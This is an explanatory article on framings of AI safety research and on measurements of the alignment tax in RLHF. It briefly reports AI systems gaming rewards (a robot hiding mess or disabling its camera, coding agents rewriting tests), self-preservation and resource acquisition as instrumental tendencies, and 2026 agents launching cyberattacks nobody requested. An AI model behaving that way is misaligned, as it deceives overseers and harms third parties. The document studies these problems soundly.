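# How framing AI safety as a brake or an enabler shaped the reception of alignment research

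## Four ways of relating alignment research to AI progress

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It developed alongside a much larger effort to make the same systems more capable, and since about 2014 researchers, companies and critics have disagreed about how the two relate. Some say alignment slows AI down. Others describe it as a cost, a condition of building AI that works, or a source of better and faster AI. These framings affect whether people fund alignment work, join it, build it into products or attack it, and a framing can persuade people even when it is false.

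### Alignment and capabilities

Capabilities research extends what an AI system can do. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) breaks truthfulness into parts that show how capabilities research differs from alignment research. A model that gets more facts right is more capable, so work on accuracy is capabilities research. But a model can know a great deal and still be dishonest, asserting things that conflict with what it knows, and training it not to do so is alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, is both. It brings the model closer to what users want, and because "users prefer smarter models", as Hendrycks and Mazeika put it, it can also make the model more capable in general.

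How much research counts as both alignment and capabilities work depends on how strictly one defines alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the term has many definitions, some of them contradictory. A common one concerns an AI's goals and values. But scientists still do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so much current research defines alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". By that definition, a translation system that makes fewer mistakes is also better aligned, because its makers intended it to translate well. A participant in the forum discussion *Alignment and capabilities* calls the distinction "not fuzzy at all", but that depends on a much narrower definition, in which alignment means ensuring that the first AI able to wipe out humanity cares enough not to.

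Which framing is true depends largely on how alignment is defined. In the wide sense, alignment means that AI behaves as intended, so alignment work makes AI more useful almost by definition. Whether it does so in the narrow sense is an open question, and a company could sell many products without ever answering it. Researchers have tended to measure alignment in the wide sense. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that chat models' scores for alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with their general capabilities and with the computing power used to train them. That result applies to the models and tests of its time, and it provides little evidence about alignment in the narrow sense, which those tests were not designed to measure.

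Sorting research by its effects is also difficult. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo points out that nobody can foresee where a deep result will be useful, and that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. (Most machine learning research, Ngo adds, is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it improves performance on some narrow task.) Ngo would instead classify research by its character, placing it closer to the alignment end of the spectrum if it concerns a model's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour, and if it tries to understand what goes on inside the model. One commenter preferred to classify research by the researcher's goals. Ngo replied that readers would then have to look into an author's beliefs before knowing what kind of paper it was, and that grants would go to people who professed the right beliefs.

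*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) later applied the same worst-case criterion. It argues that alignment research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas mainstream AI research shows what the system can do. If a model passes 99.9% of a test, the alignment researcher is interested in the remaining 0.1%.

### The four framings

In the **brake framing**, safety slows AI down. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes safety progress, meaning better methods for making AI safe, from capability restraint, meaning a decision to hold development back. The brake framing uses "safety" for both, though only restraint slows development directly. Alignment research gets called a brake when its advocates ask for more time to do it, or when a company holds a model back until the research catches up.

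The **tax framing** treats safety as a loss of performance, money or time that developers can measure and reduce. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines this "alignment tax" by comparing an aligned system with a merely useful one. The framing turns a moral dispute into an engineering problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect future developers to weigh the benefits of safety features against their drawbacks, so research that reduces a feature's drawbacks now makes its later adoption more likely.

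The **prerequisite framing** treats safety as part of building AI that works, so real progress requires safety and there is no trade-off between them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2014 that alignment belongs to AI just as "containment is an intrinsic part of modern nuclear fusion research" (quoted in Nielsen 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). A fusion reactor that cannot contain its plasma produces no power, so no fusion physicist regards containment as a rival to progress. Whether the analogy holds for AI depends on whether a badly aligned system fails as obviously. Ngo's comparison with computer security suggests that it may not. Security would ideally be part of ordinary software engineering, but highly secure systems seldom appear unless security is some team's main priority, because insecure software works well enough to sell.

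In the **accelerant framing**, alignment work makes AI more useful or speeds its progress. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide written largely for capabilities researchers, recommends alignment work because it can improve capabilities and enable a company to launch a product.

More than one of these framings can be true of the same work, because they rest on different comparisons. The tax framing compares a system with an unaligned version of itself, while the accelerant framing often concerns the pace of a whole industry. A safety method might slightly lower a model's test scores and still make a company willing to release it sooner.

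Supporters and opponents of slowing AI both describe safety as a brake. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asks AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down, and he does not propose halting development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has likewise written that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, in a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). On the opposing side, some policymakers and investors associate "safety" with compliance costs, slowdowns and lost market share, according to AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*. This account is second-hand, since AE Studio does alignment research and was arguing against the view.

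The accelerant framing has also been used both to promote alignment research and to warn about it. AE Studio presents alignment as a way to keep a competitive edge. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, makes nearly the same factual claim as a warning. Critch writes that alignment advances "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning the time left before very powerful AI arrives, because once companies can make a system do what they want, they immediately use that ability to ship products faster. Critch was arguing against the belief that technical safety work helps humanity no matter who uses it, not against fast releases as such, and thinks shorter timelines could make people safer in some situations. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) went further, calling it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards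 human-level AI for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

Critch and Conjecture both take the dangers of AI seriously. So when people use the accelerant framing as a warning, they are mostly debating which safety work to do with others who also care about safety. Some critics use the framing in a more hostile way, accusing AI labs of "pretending to do alignment while doing capabilities", as the forum user TW123 summed up the charge.

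### Differential technological development

Much of this disagreement starts from an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that a ban on a commercially valuable technology would almost certainly be broken, and that with something like self-replicating nanobots, a single violation could destroy humanity. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which meant holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For instance, vaccines should come before new biological weapons, and defences against nanobots before the nanobots spread.

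Bostrom offered differential progress as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole, according to the reference entry *Differential progress*. He returned to the principle in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machines that outperform humans at nearly everything. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, presents it alongside a separate policy that decision-makers might consider, slowing the development of superintelligence itself. Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022) later treated the idea academically in *Differential technology development*, using low-emission energy as their example of a technology whose early arrival limits harm.

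For AI, the principle of differential development means widening the lead of safety over capabilities, either by advancing safety research or by slowing capabilities. An example of the first approach is a May 2026 scientific meeting, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute describes as an effort to drive investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with capabilities. Amodei's proposal is an example of the second. Someone who accepts the principle can favour either or both.

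Research that increases both safety and capabilities is harder to judge. Bostrom's 2002 paper treats a development that helps offence and defence equally as roughly neutral for security, but most developments do not help both equally, and the principle gives no way to weigh one against the other. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare three models. Model B is safer than model A and no more capable, so it is an improvement. Model C is both safer and more capable than A, and it is hard to tell whether it is an improvement, because greater intelligence can help a system avoid accidents and can also make it more destructive. They suggest that researchers should improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and that the more cautious should avoid capability gains altogether.

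Suppose a project completes two years' worth of alignment work and brings dangerous AI one year closer. It is worth doing under the ratio rule but not under the cautious rule. Which rule is right depends largely on whether extra researchers can make up for lost calendar time. If alignment needs a series of discoveries that each depend on the last, they cannot, and the project is not worth doing.

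Researchers can follow the cautious rule in some fields. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike a model's training data. In image classifiers, detection tends to improve as accuracy improves, but some methods improve detection without substantially raising general capability. They also warn against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing because capabilities can help safety as well as harm it.

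The principle of differential development can support either slowing AI down or racing to build more powerful AI as a safety measure, depending on which technology is considered dangerous. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because it could help with other risks, including nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential development, and attributes the change partly to which danger is in the news. But Pachocki, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), makes a similar argument. He calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest case for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, and adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

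### Effects, and the trouble with finding causes

If a framing has consequences, they should show up in funding, recruitment, what laboratories adopt, and how critics respond. The link is easiest to explain for laboratories. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* argues that companies optimise based on the costs and benefits of alignment that they know about, so telling them about a benefit they had missed can change what they build. In that case, the description alone would affect their choices, without any change in the technology.

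The evidence on how the accelerant framing affected recruitment is ambiguous. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* complains that people who worry about AI increasingly withdraw from useful work for fear of speeding it up. If so, the field has lost recruits who took the accelerant framing as a warning. But in an AE Studio survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, reported in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. These could both be true, because the survey would not have included anyone whom the warning had driven out of the field.

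Dates alone will not settle such questions, because other things changed at the same time as the framings. Commenters on Ngo's post trace the habit of calling commercial models "aligned" to OpenAI publications of 2021 and January 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022. A student who took up alignment in 2023 might have done so because they had heard that alignment makes AI useful, or because they had used ChatGPT. Competition and capital investment also rose after the release, and safety teams can grow along with the industry even if nobody changes their mind about safety. Decisions can also influence framings, as when a company decides what to do and then picks the description that suits the decision.

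Incidents raise the same problem, and Amodei is a clear example. In late January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*), which called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was asking the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) that same month, state lawmakers had cited reports of similar behaviour and called it "a warning shot to us all". On this account, events changed Amodei's framing, and the same events would have made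 people more receptive to the brake framing whoever proposed it.

A less flattering explanation is self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that binds everyone, so Anthropic's interests and its stated fears supported the same policy. The essay alone cannot show which of them motivated its position.

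## The 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI

In an open letter of January 2015, more than eleven years before Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, a group of AI researchers recommended more research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". They did not ask anyone to slow down. Thousands of people signed, and by that summer 37 teams had won grants to do the research. Stuart Russell, who drafted the letter, held the prerequisite framing, but the signatories agreed to a weaker claim than his.

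### The alarm of 2014

In 2014 the best-known warnings about AI came from people who did not do AI research. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, talked about "summoning the demon", the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay for the website Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier summed up Musk's and Hawking's position as "They must be stopped." Lanier thought the fear was a kind of religious mythology that distracted people from practical problems. He argued that if cheap drones start killing people, society has to deal with the drones whether software or disaffected teenagers are directing them.

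Many AI researchers disliked the subject too. Russell explained why to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was looking into AI, in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He said researchers associated the topic with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials. They were also deeply invested in AI's benefits, so they sometimes took talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their field. But Russell thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the risks. He suggested a retreat of about a dozen researchers, and expected that publishing a framework would take a few years after that. He considered government funding unlikely until it was published.

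A better framing could help with the hostility. It could not supply the missing framework.

### Russell's argument

In November 2014 Russell replied to the discussion of Lanier's essay with a comment called "Of Myths and Moonshine". He recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as moonshine, and a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story to show how unreliable an expert's confident "never" or "not for centuries" is.

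The argument is that a flawed objective does more damage as the system pursuing it gets better, even if the system is neither conscious nor malicious. AI researchers try to build systems that make good decisions, and they define a good decision as one that scores well on an objective the designer supplied. But the designer may leave out something people care about, so, as Russell put it in another essay for Edge, "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". If the score depends on only some of the things the system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, since nothing in the objective stops it. A capable system will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

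Russell concluded that AI researchers should change the goal of their field from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He called regulating basic research infeasible and misdirected. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that Russell advised, included this point in its summary, *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

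The comparison with containment in fusion research dates from this comment. Nine months earlier, Russell had used a different nuclear comparison in a conversation with GiveWell, saying that society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if people saw it as safe. That argument is about public opinion, and a company could meet its condition with good public relations. The fusion comparison is about engineering, and it makes control part of the researcher's job. Russell used it again in the slides for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, to answer an imagined critic who objects "You're just Luddites!!" He replied that the goal was to let AI research continue by ensuring that its results are beneficial.

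Russell is also known for comparing AI safety to bridge building. Civil engineers have no separate specialty in bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. This comparison does not appear in the Edge comment, those slides or an interview Russell gave in March 2015, so it probably came later, and the letter's first readers would have known the fusion version. The bridge is the better comparison in one respect, because a badly designed bridge, unlike a fusion reactor without containment, can carry traffic for years before it falls.

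That difference affects whether the framing was true. In the March interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell imagined a domestic robot that finds no food in the fridge and cooks the family's cat. He argued that one or two such incidents would put people off buying robots, so companies have a huge economic incentive to get values right. This is a good argument about failures that customers notice, but Russell said he did not know whether values that work well enough for one generation of systems would keep more intelligent ones in line.

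Russell went further in *If We Succeed* (2022), where he expected the standard approach, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective, to become "progressively untenable" in real-world use. He also thought the field would probably rely less on end-to-end deep learning. Instead, deep learning produced today's commercial AI, which companies have sold widely without proof that it is aligned. If "provably aligned" is the standard, alignment has not been a prerequisite for commercial progress so far. Russell could fairly reply that AI has not yet been put to its most demanding uses.

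### From Puerto Rico to the letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. It brought together AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers and people who studied AI risk. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised that nobody's statements would be shared outside the conference without permission, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, paid for the conference, as Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reported in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

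FLI published the letter within days, and it is on the institute's website as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its text is almost entirely cheerful. The signatories describe the field's successes, call the potential benefits "huge" and mention the end of disease and poverty. They say it is important to learn how to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but they do not say what the pitfalls are. The words "risk", "danger", "safety" and "superintelligence" do not occur in the letter.

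Russell softened his own language considerably in one passage of the letter. In the slides, he observed that small improvements in AI are worth billions, under the heading "An industry arms race". The letter describes the same pattern as a "virtuous cycle", in which small improvements are worth large sums of money and attract more investment.

The letter also uses the prerequisite framing less than one might expect from Russell, its author. The signatories recommend research on making AI as useful to society as possible, in addition to research on making it more capable. They say that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", and they call work on social benefit an expansion of the field. But someone could sign this and still regard safety as a worthwhile extra for other people to work on. Russell wanted to change the goal of the whole field, while the letter asked only for additional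 research.

More than 70 people had signed the letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included the president of the main association of AI researchers (AAAI), the head of Microsoft's research lab and all three founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading figures in deep learning, are also near the top of the list. When AAAI's magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter, the editor counted nearly 7,000 signatures, and the total eventually passed 11,000. Anyone could sign, and the list includes filmmakers and philosophers as well as programmers, so surveys of machine-learning researchers are a better guide to what the field believed.

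### The grants

Musk signed the letter and soon afterwards promised the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research. He cited the signatures as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The researchers themselves had avoided the word "safety". FLI quoted Musk in *$11M AI safety research program launched* and wrote that the widespread agreement had moved him to act. That may be right, but FLI received the money, and Musk had been worried about AI well before the letter. He might have given the money anyway, with the letter affecting only when and where.

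Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 won a total of about $7 million. Musk's donation supplied roughly $6 million of this first round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker set up by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added the other $1,186,000 because it found more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. It also feared that talented applicants who were turned away might lose interest in AI safety for good, since this was the first formal call for proposals aimed at mainstream academics in the field.

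Open Philanthropy, one of the first large funders of AI safety research, was itself worried that safety could become a brake. Its reservations about the grant included some risk that any work in the field would draw attention and so lead to counterproductive regulation, though it expected grants like this one to reduce that risk on balance.

The call for proposals was as broad as the letter, so the 300 applications don't show that 300 groups had taken up alignment research. The winners included a study of AI's economic effects, a project on human control of weapons, and one on proving that probabilistic software is correct, which computer scientists might have pursued anyway. Only some projects dealt with alignment, including work by Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano on how machines could learn what people want. Open Philanthropy thought some winners would probably have found funding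 elsewhere, though not necessarily most of them.

The grants also failed to reach some of the researchers they were meant for. Reviewers favoured proposals under $100,000, and several applicants wondered whether so little money was worth the trouble. Some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why deep learning, already the most active area of AI, was under-represented among the winners.

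### The critics and the Luddite Award

Krakovna (2015) noted in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed the warnings altogether. The best-known dismissal came in March 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought safety research was premature, because nobody can usefully solve a problem that is so far away. This objection fits none of the four framings, since Ng was not complaining that the research would slow AI down or cost too much.

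Russell answered this in his slides. He imagined aliens emailing humanity to warn that they would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sending back an out-of-office message. Technical standards take a long time to develop, and commercial momentum only grows in the meantime. Ng and Russell disagree partly about when the systems will arrive and partly about whether early work would still be useful once they existed. Open Philanthropy funded such work but conceded that it might not contribute anything useful.

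In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used the brake framing to criticize people who warned about AI. It said their alarm could hold back AI by discouraging public and private investment. Its annual Luddite Award for the worst anti-technology ideas of 2015 went to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who received 27% of a public vote among ten nominees. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking.

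ITIF's announcement of the award does not mention the January letter, although Musk and Hawking had both signed it. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, a report for *The Independent*, linked the award to a July 2015 letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which both men had also signed. The announcement does not mention that letter either, and ITIF listed advocates of a ban on "killer robots" as a separate nominee, which lost. The only specific statement ITIF criticises in the announcement is Musk's remark about summoning the demon, so the award was aimed at general talk of doom. Atkinson noted the irony that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk, "including research to ensure that AI is safe".

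Investment in AI grew enormously over the following decade, and some of that growth came from the alarm itself. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, partly out of fear of what AI might do, and OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT. ITIF was wrong that alarm would reduce investment, at least in the case of Musk, the alarmist it criticised most.

### Wording, names and money

The first 70 people signed the letter before Musk announced his donation, so the public offer of money did not attract them, although some may have heard about it in Puerto Rico. Money much better explains the 300 grant applications, since academics apply for grants under almost any framing. The famous names probably account for much of the growth from 70 signatures to thousands, because it is easy to add one's name below Hinton's and Hawking's, but they do not explain why Hinton signed.

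The letter's mild wording helps explain its broad support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, signed it, and so did LeCun, who later became one of the most prominent opponents of that view. They probably would not both have signed a letter about extinction. The Luddite Award allows a rough comparison, because Musk and Hawking had both backed the letter and warned of AI's dangers. ITIF attacked the warnings, ignored the letter and praised Musk's safety research. This is only one think tank, but its response suggests that critics were not provoked by the names involved.

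The letter's reception depended on more than its wording. Yudkowsky and others had argued for years that advanced AI would need human-compatible goals, and most of the field had ignored them. But Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook, and the first signatories had just spent several days in private discussion, where nobody had to defend a public position. The same letter emailed by an outsider would probably have attracted far fewer signatures.

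The wording was also mild because the letter asked only for more research, which nobody had to give anything up to support. In 2023 the same institute asked for a pause in training the most powerful models. It again had famous signatories but met much fiercer opposition, and gentler wording would not have changed what it was asking for. The 2015 letter therefore shows that researchers will accept safety as an addition to their field, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept it as a constraint, as Russell's fusion comparison implies.

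### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The paper supplied much of the technical framework for ordinary researchers that Russell had found missing in 2014. It is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of real AI systems. It sets superintelligence aside on the grounds that extreme scenarios are not needed to discuss accidents and tend to make the discussion speculative.

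Their running example is a cleaning robot, which can go wrong in five ways:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, and nobody told it to care about vases.
- **Reward hacking.** If the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it can cover the mess up or switch off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** People cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from limited feedback that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a stray phone.
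- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The first two problems apply Russell's argument about incomplete objectives to small cases, such as a robot that breaks a vase. Ng's objection mostly fails against such cases, because a robot that breaks vases is a problem for people building robots now. The paper also frames safety as a prerequisite more strongly than the letter did. The signatories had recommended research alongside capabilities work, whereas the paper describes defects that would make a product bad at its job.

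The letter and the grants may have helped produce the paper, but the same few people were involved throughout. Steinhardt, then a graduate student, sat in on Russell's 2014 conversation with GiveWell and signed the letter early. Christiano also signed it and won one of the grants. Amodei helped Open Philanthropy assess the applications. They might well have written something similar without the letter. It is less clear whether machine-learning researchers would have given it as much attention if the letter had not already made the subject respectable.

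"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has aged better than most AI research from 2016. It had to illustrate reward hacking largely with imaginary robots and simple games. Developers now see reward hacking regularly in commercial language models, for instance when a coding agent rewrites the tests its program was supposed to pass.

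## Measuring the alignment tax, from human feedback to reasoning models

Researchers who agreed that AI should be safe still had to ask what developers would give up to make it safe. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky described the sacrifice as a delay, in 2019 Paul Christiano called it a tax, and from 2021 AI companies measured it in language models. They first found a low tax, and for large models sometimes a negative one, meaning that the aligned model also performed better. But those experiments measured something much narrower than the delay Yudkowsky had in mind, and researchers have since found a tax again in models trained to reason.

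### From a delay to a tax

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and because its builders cannot always use the fastest method. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success, while the other takes every shortcut. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less. He drew his evidence from other kinds of engineering. For instance, most of the cost of a rocket goes toward keeping it from exploding, and NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line.

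Christiano introduced the word "tax" in a talk in August 2019. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, this is the first attested use, and Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. If the best way to get a competent system is to accept less confidence that it is trying to do what its users want, the tax is the competence users lose by refusing. Christiano called it the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

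The tax could in principle range from zero to total, and LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes both extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If the tax is total, an aligned system is useless, so the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI.

According to the EA Forum entry on the subject, Christiano saw two ways to respond to the alignment tax. People can pay it, for example because campaigners persuade a company to do so or because companies agree to do so together. Or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. A newsletter summary posted under *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's post about the talk, adds that much policy work amounts to improving society's ability to pay. The tax framing therefore gave both campaigners and engineers problems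 to work on, though AI companies mostly focused on reducing the tax.

The new word also changed what people counted. Yudkowsky meant the calendar time that alignment would add to a whole project, which nobody could observe without building the same advanced AI twice. A loss of competence is much easier to measure, because researchers can test one model before and after aligning it.

### Leike's three taxes

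In December 2022, Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's alignment team, again counted delay as part of the alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, separated a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. The performance tax is how much worse an aligned model does at some task than an unaligned version. The development tax is what the company spends on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

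Leike proposed converting the performance tax into money by asking how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the old standard. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on one task in ten, the tax is 30%. (The post gives 40%, but the model would have had to write one of the four anyway.)

For the other two taxes, Leike gave figures from InstructGPT, OpenAI's aligned version of its GPT-3 language model. He guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The alignment work had taken about nine months, but by late 2022 OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to produce a fairly good model within three months.

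How large an alignment tax a company can bear depends on what the model is for. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a commercial model, because customers can easily switch to a competitor's. An AI that does alignment research doesn't face that competition. If its work would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a company could still afford.

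### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Most of the early measurements concern RLHF. A language model like GPT-3 first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

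OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers produces six comparisons between pairs, and ranking nine produces 36, so this is an efficient way to collect opinions.

Next, OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

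P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and to 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model that tries hard enough for a high score will find answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned to imitate the contractors:

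total reward = score − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

Suppose the model has become ten times as likely to give an answer as it was before this stage. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so if β is 0.1, the answer loses about 0.23 points. The model will move that far only if the reward model scores the answer at least that much higher than the alternatives. A larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour and abilities.

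### The first measurements

The earliest of these experiments, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), used a much simpler method than RLHF. The researchers, at Anthropic, put 14 invented conversations, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, in front of whatever the user typed. They could measure the tax by running the same tests with and without the conversations.

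Askell and colleagues tried this on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. On two tests of Python programming, the conversations significantly lowered the scores of small models, apparently by confusing them, but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the conversations slightly lowered scores for models of every size, though changing the format of the questions had a far larger effect. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger alignment methods might still impose an alignment tax.

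RLHF is a stronger method, and in March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues reported that it did reduce performance on some tasks. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. They called this an alignment tax and worried that it gave people a reason to use unaligned models. To reduce it, they mixed some of the web text GPT-3 was trained on into the reinforcement learning stage. This reduced the losses on every test, and InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on common sense but still scored lower on translation and reading comprehension.

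Simply increasing the drift penalty lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored reading comprehension. This is probably because the penalty discourages every change, including those the contractors wanted, whereas the web text only requires the model to stay good at ordinary text.

The contractors greatly preferred InstructGPT despite the remaining losses. They chose its answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The extra training also took little computing. For the largest model, imitating the contractors took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 1.6%. Leike's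 5–20% is several times higher because it also covers staff, contractors and software.

But Ouyang and colleagues mostly trained InstructGPT to be helpful, and they put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when the two conflicted in training. The model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and when asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. The 1.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about the alignment tax of training a model to refuse.

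A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic trained models to be both helpful and harmless. Some crowdworkers asked models for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer so that the models could learn to avoid it.

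Small models again did worse on general tests, a decline Bai and colleagues described as "severe" alignment taxes, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on nearly every test. Size may not fully explain the difference. The crowdworkers had mostly compared answers from the largest model, so the small models were trained on examples unlike their own output.

The bonus for large models was also modest. After RLHF, they beat the original models when the prompt contained only a question, but did about the same when it also included worked examples. On Python problems, RLHF improved the largest model, but adding a few coding examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better. This suggests that RLHF mainly made it easier to draw out abilities the models already had. That made them more useful, since customers do not want to write examples for every request.

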